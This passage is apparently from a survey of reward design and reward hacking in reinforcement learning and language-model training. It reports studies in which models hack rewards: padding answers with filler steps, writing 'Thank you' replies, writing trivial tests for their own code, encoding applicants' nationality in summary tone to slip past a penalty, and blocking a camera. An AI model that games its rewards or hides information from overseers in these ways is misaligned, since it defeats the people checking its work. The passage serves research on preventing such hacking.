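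This suggests making honest success easier or more valuable early in training. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a generous reward for honest answers and then cut the reward. On a harder version of the logic task, the model stayed at least 67 percent honest at a payoff that, when used from the start of training, reduced the same model's honesty to between 4 and 15 percent. But the reward can be too generous. When pr was three times b, both of their code models ended up calling about half of all correct functions buggy.

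Their experiments did not divide advantages by the standard deviation. They calculate that doing so would have helped honesty in one of their models by lowering the payoff required for honesty to r = b. This is probably because, when every honest attempt in a group succeeds, even a payoff slightly above b separates those attempts from the bluffs, and the division magnifies the difference, as it would for dishonest answers that stood out.

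Tests of trained models also suggest that difficulty encourages exploitation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares standard tasks with harder versions that have the same loopholes but need more steps, use more data or allow smaller budgets. On the harder versions, GPT-4o's exploit rate rose from 0.9 to 4.1 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0 to 1.8 percent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern for most of the five models it tested on three puzzle games, with ten runs at each level of difficulty. These results fit the idea that a model turns to an exploit when doing the task as intended becomes harder than exploiting it. However, neither study trained the models, so the results do not show that sparse rewards taught them to do this.

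Hacking can therefore depend on the choice of training problems as well as on the reward. In *SimHack*, the researchers predicted which orderings of problems were less risky and which individual problems contributed most to hacking. Further training runs confirmed that acting on these predictions delayed hacking and improved task performance.

### From a sparse reward to a dense one

When designers replace a sparse reward with a denser one, they usually work by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92 percent had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same in all eight publications whose authors described their process. These authors typically started with a weighted sum of terms and adjusted it until the agent drove acceptably.

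Their experiment with 30 experts used a task called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of a small grid and water is in another. At each step, the agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it is hungry after any step on which it does not eat. The true reward is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

The experts chose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. Most were doctoral students, and the rest were a postdoctoral researcher, master's students and advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour and received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. A reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the true reward and some of the participants' choices.

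| Reward | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Thirsty, not hungry | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Participant 25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Participant 20, early attempt | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Participant 20, final choice | −5 | 15 | 5 | 100 |

Participant 25's reward values look sensible as a ranking of how good each situation is, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 at every step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has about a 39 percent chance of reaching it without becoming thirsty, and it loses 1 for every step on which it is both hungry and thirsty. About 83 percent of the participants weighed situations this way, while only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate.

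The researchers then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and compared how well it performed with the best policy for the true reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed this test, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 are the 53 percent that did not describe the task correctly. Many of these mistakes would have gone unnoticed if the rewards had been tested only with food and water in adjacent corners.

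Other rewards were *overfitted*, meaning that they worked well with one algorithm or group of settings and badly with others. The researchers first showed this could happen by training Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions. They ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the true task, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The correlations between rankings were only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Noise probably lowered these figures, since each average covered only ten agents, but the largest differences persisted when the researchers repeated those comparisons with 1,000 agents.

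They also compared four algorithms on 107 of the participants' rewards and found correlations from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the sparse true reward.

To look for overfitting, the researchers took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68 percent), an earlier reward did much better than the final choice with at least one algorithm. With one algorithm, Participant 20's early attempt scored 138,092 over training, while the final choice scored 1,031. An overfitted reward may still describe the task correctly, so this is not reward hacking. But if the designer later changes the algorithm, the agent may fail to learn, and the designer may start adjusting the reward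 again.

The participants in this study did not need a denser reward, because every available algorithm could learn from the sparse one, yet 97 percent of them added rewards for other things. The fewer-parts argument does not account for the fact that designers who start with a sparse reward often add to it.

Language models can also design rewards by trial and error, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods for this. Two of the researchers rated videos of the resulting policies. Of 67 policies trained to control a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place scored about as well, so the benchmark's reward was also exploitable. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point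 pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Only two people rated the videos, but few would disagree with them about these cases.

Designers can also check a reward directly, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes measuring how well the reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. This measure is only as reliable as the preferences the person gives.

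### Rewards that are sparse and informative

A reward can guide an agent without being dense. Suppose three rooms lie in a row, with the goal in the last, and the designer adds 1 to the reward when the agent moves forward into the next room and subtracts 1 when it moves back. Without discounting, this is potential-based shaping with the room number as the potential, and the added reward is zero on every step inside a room. With discounting, the same potential would add a small penalty to most steps, so the reward would no longer be sparse.

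*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a method that searches for such rewards. The designer limits how many non-goal states can have a reward. The method then looks for the most informative reward within that limit, while requiring that every optimal policy under the new reward also be optimal under the original one.

*Informativeness* here depends on how far ahead an agent has to look to see that the right action is better. For a policy π that is optimal for the task, the gap for action a in state s is

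δₕ(s,a) = Qₕ(s,π(s)) − Qₕ(s,a)

where Qₕ counts rewards only up to h steps ahead. If the only reward is at a goal ten steps away, an agent that looks five steps ahead sees a gap of zero, so a wrong action looks as good as the right one. The method tries to bring these short-sighted gaps close to the true long-run gap.

Potential-based shaping with the optimal value function as the potential does this perfectly, but it puts rewards almost everywhere. Devidze's algorithm instead adds one rewarded state at a time, choosing whichever helps most. Tests included a 49-cell grid of four rooms, with up to five rewarded states besides the goal, and a task in which the agent must first fetch a key. Devidze reports that the algorithm was effective on both.

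Like potential-based shaping, the method preserves any mistakes in the original reward. It also needs a teacher who already knows the optimal policies, which limits its use on unsolved problems. For these problems, Devidze describes a version in which the agent learns its own extra rewards without a teacher.

### Learning from failed attempts

Another approach is to keep the reward sparse and learn more from each attempt. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) compare this to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn something about aiming from it.

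The agent receives a goal as part of its input and stores every step of its attempt. The algorithm then stores the same steps again with a different goal, such as the place where the puck ended up, and recalculates the rewards so that the attempt counts as a success at the new goal. The agent learns from both versions, so the learning algorithm must be able to use experience gathered while pursuing another goal.

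The simplest test in "Hindsight Experience Replay" was a row of switches that the agent flipped one at a time to match a target pattern. The agent received −1 at every step until the whole pattern was right. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that explores at random will almost never succeed. A standard algorithm solved the task with up to 13 switches, and adding hindsight replay raised the limit to 50.

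They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a point in the air, with a reward that depended only on whether the object was close enough to its target. The arm learned none of these tasks with the standard algorithm, and nearly mastered all of them with hindsight replay. To help the arm learn the lifting task, they started half of the training attempts with the box already in the gripper. They later found that sometimes placing the target on the table made this unnecessary.

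In "Hindsight Experience Replay", a robot arm failed at every task when the pass-or-fail reward was replaced with rewards based on the object's distance from the target, with or without hindsight replay. The paper suggests that these rewards differed too much from the actual condition for success, and that penalties for moving the box the wrong way discouraged exploration. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all. The experiment tested only fairly simple dense rewards, and replaced the pass-or-fail reward with them instead of adding them to it, so it provides little evidence about potential-based shaping.

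Hindsight replay remains a standard remedy for sparse rewards, and *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) recommends it. It suits tasks where every outcome would have been a success for some other goal. When the task is to move a box to a target position, wherever the box ends up could have been the target, but it is harder to say which other problem a failed computer program would have solved.

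Hindsight replay also doesn't correct flaws in the check that determines the reward. In the pushing task, the arm learned a mixture of pushing the box and rolling it, because the reward depended only on where the box ended up. Rolling is harmless for a sealed box, but with an open bottle the arm could earn the same reward while spilling the contents, and hindsight replay would help it learn to do so.

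## Pass-or-fail, partial credit and step rewards in language models

A language model writes its answers in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Yang and colleagues describe this as a Markov decision process. The state is the question plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to that text to form the next state. A run ends when the model writes a special end token or reaches a length limit. Developers nearly always set γ to 1, so a reward at the end is worth the same however long the answer is.

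Some distinctions that matter for a cleaning robot do not apply to language models. The next state contains both the previous state and the action, so a next-state reward can express anything that an action reward can. Adding a given token to a given text always has the same result, so there are no chance outcomes over which to redistribute a reward. Because the text only gets longer, the model can never return to an earlier state, so it cannot collect reward by going in circles as the bicycle did. It can still write the same kind of step repeatedly, which can bring in just as much reward.

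The simplest reward for a task with checkable answers is *pass-or-fail*, which gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. *Partial credit* also depends only on the result, but it allows values in between, such as the share of tests that a program passes. It arrives no earlier than a pass-or-fail reward, so it is denser only in the sense that fewer answers get the same reward.

A *process reward model* is a neural network that scores each step of the reasoning, where a step is typically a line or a short paragraph. It learns from labelled examples, and in PRM800K, a widely used collection, people labelled every step by hand. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) labelled steps more cheaply by having a model complete each unfinished solution eight times. They marked the latest step correct if at least one completion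 reached the right answer. If the model has a 20 percent chance of reaching the right answer from a step, that step therefore has about an 83 percent chance of being labelled correct.

Labels of this kind measure whether the right answer can still be reached, which is closer to the value of a state than to its reward. A step that adds nothing to the solution leaves the answer just as reachable, so it can score as well as a useful step.

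### Partial credit with the same answer key

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, removed two, four, six or eight paragraphs from long documents and trained language models to put them back in order. The correct order earned a reward of 1. In one version, any other order that used each paragraph once earned a reward equal to the fraction of paragraphs in the right place. In the other, it earned nothing. Both versions used the original document as the answer key and gave the full reward only for the correct order, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of reward density.

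Eight paragraphs have 40,320 possible orders. A random guess will almost never be completely right, but it puts one paragraph in the right place on average, which earns an eighth of the full reward under partial credit. With two paragraphs, pass-or-fail and partial credit give identical rewards, because placing one paragraph correctly also places the other. About a fifth of the training documents had two paragraphs, and the models trained on these first, so even with pass-or-fail rewards, a random guess would succeed half the time at the start of training.

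On RULER, a benchmark of tasks with long documents, LLaMA-3.1-8B did about equally well after training with either reward, but Qwen2.5-7B did much worse after training with the pass-or-fail reward. Xiao and colleagues suspect that rare rewards made Qwen's training unstable. The difference seems to be in how well the models learned, not how much they hacked, since the task offers no easier way to earn the full reward.

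*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect on two artificial tasks. In one, a model had to produce a particular line from a film, and partial credit depended on how many single-character changes were needed to turn its text into that line. In the other, it had to find how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation, a single problem taken from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows how often each model succeeded.

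| Task and model | Before training | After pass-or-fail | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film line, Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Film line, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Film line, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Film line, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

Partial credit made little difference to a model that already produced the line 3.5 percent of the time, and none to a model that never produced it. It helped most when a model produced the line occasionally, but too rarely to learn from pass-or-fail rewards.

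The AIME result depends heavily on the quality of the scorer, and few tasks allow one that good. A larger language model checked each attempt for five milestones. The researchers had written these for a single problem whose solution they knew, and they tested the trained model on that same problem. They also had to anticipate exploits. Equal credit for each milestone might have taught the model to stop after three, so they made the later ones worth more, with rewards of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. They deducted 0.3 for repetitive reasoning and 0.5 for leaving out a final answer.

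Even so, one run ended with a high reward and no correct answers. Clay and colleagues had first trained a copy of the model to avoid the right answer, 117. When they then trained it with partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6, the total for the five milestones. They interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate reasoning. But their reward also gave 0.6 for answering 118, a known near miss, regardless of the reasoning, so the model may simply have learned to answer 118.

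Partial credit also had a drawback on the film line. The researchers trained a copy of Qwen3-1.7B on the line beforehand, so that the model produced it 14 percent of the time. This copy learned to reproduce the exact line more often with the pass-or-fail reward than with partial credit, probably because a line with one wrong letter already earned almost the full reward under partial credit.

### Partial credit that changes the best answer

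A comparison in text-to-SQL favoured sparse rewards. *Text-to-SQL* means turning a question into a query in SQL, a language for searching databases. In *ACE-SQL*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained one model to do this in two stages. The model first selects the database columns it needs, then writes a query using only those columns. A program runs the query and checks the result.

The researchers compared two rewards for selecting columns. Both depended on which columns the model's own successful queries had used. The sparse reward took the set of columns that these queries used most often, and gave 1 for selecting exactly that set, less a deduction of up to 0.5 for a long answer. The dense reward was

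coverage − 0.5 × noise

where coverage is the largest share of any successful set that the selection includes, and noise is the share of selected columns that no successful query has used.

| | Column selection | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| With the sparse reward | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| With the dense reward | 62.3% | 62.1% |

The sparse reward improved column selection by 2.7 points and the dense reward by 0.8. The researchers measured this by giving the selected columns to a separate model that writes queries. The dense reward also made the whole system 1.5 points worse than at the start, or about 23 more wrong answers on a test of 1,534 questions.

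Chen and colleagues suggest that the model hacked the dense reward by choosing plausible but incomplete sets of columns. A selection that missed one column out of four still earned 0.75, even though the query might be impossible to write without that column. The formula can also give full reward to a selection that earns nothing under the sparse reward. If some successful queries used columns A and B, and others used A, C and D, selecting all four earns the full dense reward because the selection contains a complete successful set and every column in it appears in some successful query. The two rewards therefore differ in which selections score best, as well as in density, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of density. A fairer comparison would have used a dense reward that measured overlap with the sparse reward's target.

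The density of the reward probably also did some harm, though. One network performs both stages, and while column selection had a graded reward, query writing was still pass-or-fail. The model learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward, which happens much less often when the reward is graded. The researchers found that through much of training, the updates for selecting columns were about twice as large as those for writing queries. This may explain why the whole system got worse while column selection got slightly better.

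### Adding up the scores for each step

The clearest cases of hacking involve process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B on mathematics problems with a reward of 5 for a correct answer plus up to 1 for each step. These rewards were added together, as is normal in reinforcement learning, so six high-scoring steps could earn more than a correct answer.

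The model learned to write more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9. It then wrote steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. Some of these scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but any positive score adds to the total. The answer's return reached 146, while a correct solution in five steps could have earned at most 10.

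The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark after training with different rewards. An *outcome reward model* is a network that predicts whether the final answer is right.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and outcome model | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
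| Correct answer and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer and step scores with both | 31.4% |

The figure for summed step scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because the model got worse after that. Rescaling the scores to a standard range only delayed the decline, and accuracy fell from 29.7 percent after two passes to 12.4 percent after five.

The outcome model neither helped nor hurt. Gao and colleagues think this is because it only estimates something that the answer key already provides.

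### Making extra steps worthless

*Clip* and *Delta* are two changes that Gao and colleagues made to the step scores. Clip replaces each score r with

min(r − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. Steps that score above the threshold earn nothing, and steps below it lose reward, so no extra step can raise the total.

Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing because the reward for the answer already covers it. For a solution with K steps, the total is

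(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + r_{K−1} = r₁

The terms cancel much as they do in potential-based shaping, and only the first step's score remains. The method differs slightly from potential-based shaping because the model can influence its first step's score, but it can gain from that only once. The step scores still guide training because the algorithm credits each step with the rewards from that point on, which add up to the step's own score plus the reward for the answer.

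Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Stop Summation* to judge a solution by its lowest-scoring step, because one mistake can ruin a proof. This is already the usual method when a process reward model is used to choose the best of several finished answers. In their *min-form* method, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get a return of zero.

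An example with invented scores shows how the methods differ. Clip's threshold is 0.7, and the totals exclude any reward for the final answer.

| Solution | Sum | Clip | Delta | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps (0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8) | 3.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| The same, with ten filler steps at 0.9 in the middle | 12.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| One wrong step (0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8) | 2.7 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
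| The same, with ten filler steps at 0.9 in the middle | 11.7 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| One step, then stop (0.9) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Summing gives a padded solution with a mistake in it over three times the reward of a short, sound one. Padding makes no difference under the other three methods.

But the minimum has the opposite weakness, because leaving out a step can never lower it. A model that writes one safe step and stops therefore gets a higher reward than a model that solves the problem. Clip has a milder form of this weakness, because a model can avoid all deductions by writing very little. Gao and colleagues always included a reward for the correct answer, which counteracts this.

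In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum. They multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), where a small T puts nearly all the weight on the worst step, and then add up the results as usual. With their setting of T = 0.1, the example solution with one wrong step gets 0.204 instead of 0.2. The approximation still rewards padding slightly. The ten filler steps raise the sound solution's total from 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 3.4 to 12.4 when the scores are simply added.

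### What happened with the minimum in training

Cheng and colleagues tested the methods on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a process reward model trained on PRM800K. When they added up the scores for the reasoning steps, training collapsed after 25 steps, even in a run that also used some checked answers. By training step 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30 percent on five benchmarks, down from 39.5 percent before training. The reward model had given high scores to the opening steps, in which Qwen thinks about how to approach the problem, and low scores to its faulty solutions, so Qwen learned to do the thinking and leave out the solution.

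With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps. The next table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks. The last column is for a model that received step scores for all the problems and pass-or-fail rewards for a tenth of them.

| Model | Before training | Pass-or-fail only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
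| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

(The paper gives 49.3 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores only, but the five results behind this figure average 48.3.)

Training on step scores reached about the same accuracy as training on checked answers, in only about 30 percent as many training steps. Combining the two worked best for all three models, but the largest gain came mostly from one small benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained five points over pass-or-fail training, and four and a half of those came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems.

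These figures also come from the best saved version of each model, so they leave out what happened later. In every experiment with step scores alone, the model eventually began to hack them. In the run the paper describes in detail, this happened at training step 270. The step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the model wrote replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues blame the design of the scorer, which processes a solution from the beginning and scores each step without information about whether anything follows. "Thank you" contains no error as an opening line, so it can score well. Using the minimum step score probably made this worse, since a reply with no further steps has no weak step to lower the score.

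Checking the answers to 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to prevent this, because a polite reply never matches an answer key. But when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores for Qwen2.5-7B, the model began to write long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these answers a reward of 0 did not help much, because the model began repeating itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

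The training algorithm also created an exploit. An alternative version compared each step's reward with the average step reward of the other answers, which put answers with many steps at a disadvantage. The model learned to write its whole solution as one very long step, so the process reward model no longer had separate steps to judge.

### Density or the quality of the scorer

Gao and colleagues got 11.2 percent accuracy when they summed step scores and 30.7 percent when they applied Delta to the same kind of scores. Both rewards were dense and used the same type of scorer, so neither density nor the scorer alone can explain the collapse. The scorer gave undeserved credit to filler in both cases, but the model could collect that credit repeatedly only when the scores were summed. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of the sum and the minimum leads to the same conclusion.

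Changing how the scores are combined does not correct the scorer's mistakes, however. It limits how much reward the model can get from them, and when the minimum score was used, the model eventually found a mistake that gave enough reward to exploit. A more reliable source of reward stopped that exploit, even though this reward was sparse and covered only a tenth of the problems.

Density had the clearest effect on learning. Denser rewards improved Qwen2.5-7B's learning in document reconstruction, where the answer key was exact, and probably explain why Cheng and colleagues' models learned faster. The text-to-SQL and AIME experiments changed both the density and the content of the reward. Their results were opposite, and their dense rewards also differed in quality. The AIME milestones described real progress on one known problem, while the text-to-SQL formula for column selection gave high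 scores to selections that might not work.

### Why developers chose outcome rewards

The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek strongly influenced how others train reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with one reward for a correct result, checked by rules or software tests, and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers. The model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Because of its initial accuracy, pass-or-fail training had far more successes to build on than it did with Clay and colleagues' weaker models.

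DeepSeek's researchers decided against neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models hack them in large-scale training, and retraining the reward models would take a lot of computing power. They also thought that imposing human patterns of reasoning might stop the model from finding better ones. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises DeepSeek's account of an early, unsuccessful attempt to use process reward models. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct, and they concluded that a learned step reward inevitably leads to hacking.

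Most of these reasons concern the scorer. DeepSeek's researchers rejected learned models that score each step, but also those that score only the final result, which give rewards as sparse as an answer check. They had to use learned reward models for tasks without checkable answers, such as general conversation. They limited these to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. They also added a graded reward that a simple rule could calculate. To stop DeepSeek-R1 from mixing languages, they rewarded the share of words in the intended language, even though this slightly reduced its performance.

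DeepCoder, a programming model released in 2025, was trained without partial credit. *Open, Compact Code Generator* reports that a program earned a reward only if it passed all 15 of the hardest tests for a problem within a time limit. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the developers meant this to keep the model from printing memorised answers or concentrating on easy cases.

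Suppose the correct output for six of the 15 tests is "impossible". A program that always prints "impossible" would get a reward of 0.4 with partial credit and 0 under DeepCoder's all-or-nothing rule. If real attempts at the problem usually fail every test, partial credit would teach the model to print "impossible". But a program that stores the answers to all 15 tests gets a reward of 1 under either rule, so requiring a full pass makes cheating harder but doesn't prevent it.

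Luo, Tan and colleagues, who led the DeepCoder project, found that some popular collections of programming problems had flawed or missing tests, which gave misleading rewards and made training unstable. They kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. This removes problems whose tests reject a correct solution, but not problems whose tests are too weak to catch incorrect programs.

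Other developers have made similar choices, including Nous Research, whose *NousCoder-14B* describes a programming model trained with a reward for the outcome of each attempt. But some published methods add rewards for length, format, style, readability and progress from step to step, according to Yang and colleagues' survey of June 2026.

Direct evidence for DeepCoder's concern about partial credit is weak so far. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found no significant difference in hacking between models rewarded only for passing every test and models rewarded in proportion to the number of tests they passed.

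## Time horizon, reward size and limits on optimisation

The boat in CoastRunners circles partly because its training gives weight to rewards far in the future. With the same invented scores as before, circling is worth more than racing at a discount factor of γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, circling is worth 10 and racing about 15, so the boat would race even though the reward is unchanged. The better option switches at about γ = 0.98.

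A short horizon can make an agent ignore distant rewards. If the game rewarded only crossing the finish line 60 steps away, a boat with γ = 0.9 would discount that reward to about 0.2 percent of its size and have almost no incentive to set off. Lowering the discount factor is also not a general solution to reward hacking, since in simulations by Karwowski and colleagues it was associated with only slightly smaller Goodhart drops.

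### Short horizons with a far-sighted overseer

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) look for a way to shorten the horizon without giving up planning. They distinguish single-step hacking, where one bad action earns a high reward, from multi-step hacking, where the exploit needs at least two steps. An agent engages in multi-step hacking if, for example, it writes easy tests for itself and then writes code that passes only those tests.

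MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses each action to maximise

r(s,a) + approval(s,a)

and ignores anything it might earn later, as if γ were 0. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

MONA cannot work with a sparse reward alone. If the only reward came at the end of the task, only the last action would earn anything, so the overseer has to supply a reward for each step. These rewards mix reward and value, and the same mixing kept the agent in the middle state in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example. But a MONA agent that gets that example's value function as approval does not add up the values across steps. In the middle state, it compares 18.6 for staying with 19.8 for moving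 to the goal, so it moves to the goal.

Farquhar and colleagues prove in general that the agent behaves optimally if the approval equals the expected value of the next state under the best policy. If the approval equals the expected value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. They also show that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence its present approval, for example by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

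### Three tests of MONA

In each experiment, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards for the same steps, so only the horizon differed.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended on the share of these tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, often with the same expected output, and then programs that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on separate, better tests. Over ten training runs with each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Models trained with MONA also tried the exploit, but easy tests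 earned them no extra reward at the step where they wrote the tests.

(The researchers had to tell Gemini that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They think this affected what it explored in subtle ways.)

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and nationality every time, because Welsh applicants always got the loan and English applicants never did. The model first summarised the application, with a penalty for any reference to nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. After ordinary training, it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses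 of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but an English teacher with the same figures as having an extremely low margin that needed careful consideration.

When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while MONA's did not change and was about as good as is possible without the nationality. The penalty does not seem to have taught the ordinary model to be secretive, because the model still hid the information when the researchers once accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded it for mentioning nationality. They suspect that Gemini was already disinclined to mention it.

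The third test used a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score twice. The approval came from the value function of the intended behaviour, with varying amounts of random noise. The agent did the task as intended with one-step optimisation and accurate approval, but it blocked the camera with a long horizon. When approval was noisy, the agent could not do the task with a short horizon but still behaved as intended with an intermediate one.

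Results from a fourth environment, a series of auctions, were inconclusive. The researchers expected agents to collude to keep prices low under ordinary training. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including bids that encoded their spending limits, but settled on honest bidding under both training methods.

### What short horizons cost

MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to recognise the exploit. However, the overseer must be able to tell which actions are likely to help without looking at what they led to. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of a trial run, in which a fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. The trained model learned to sway that copy through the tone of the summary, and the hacking came back even though the horizon was still one step.

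The same requirement limits what the agent can discover. AlphaGo's Move 37 looked like a mistake to expert players, so an overseer would not have approved it. A model can also still exploit the reward within a single step, for example by looking at the expected outputs of its tests and writing a program that lists them. A designer therefore has to keep each step small enough to check.

A shorter horizon is also not always safer. An agent can still learn the first half of an exploit if that half happens to bring a high reward by itself. The researchers also construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91, the best possible, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought better monitoring was enough for those. They presented it as preparation for systems whose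 plans people could not follow.

### Rare, very large errors

A short horizon limits how far ahead an agent looks for reward. Another approach lets it plan freely but charges it for unusual behaviour. When developers train a language model on a reward learned from human judgements, they usually subtract a penalty for departing from a *reference policy*, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is proportional to the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of

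log(probability under the new policy / probability under the reference policy)

over what the new policy does. The idea is that the learned reward is fairly accurate for the kind of answer the reference model gives.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a penalty for departing from the reference model can fail when the reward contains rare, enormous errors. The penalty depends on how often the policy does something unusual, not on how much reward it gets for it. If one unusual answer scores a million, the policy can raise its average reward by 1 by giving that answer once in a million times and behaving like the reference model otherwise.

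The KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by making large errors more common depends on how rare those errors are under the reference policy. The table shows the divergence needed for an increase of about 1 or more when errors above a given size are made more common. In one column, the reference policy produces an error larger than t with probability 1/t³, and in the other with probability e⁻ᵗ.

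| Errors larger than | New frequency | KL divergence, probability 1/t³ | KL divergence, probability e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |

When the tail of the error distribution falls as 1/t³, the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by 1 approaches zero as the policy targets larger errors, so the policy does best by seeking out the most extreme ones. When the tail falls as e⁻ᵗ, larger errors are so rare that targeting them takes more divergence. The policy can then gain 1 with the least divergence, about 0.31, by making all the higher rewards somewhat more likely.

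A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

eᵗˣ · P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the reference policy. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy and the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the reference policy. Increasing the KL penalty does not help, because the divergence it multiplies is already close to zero.

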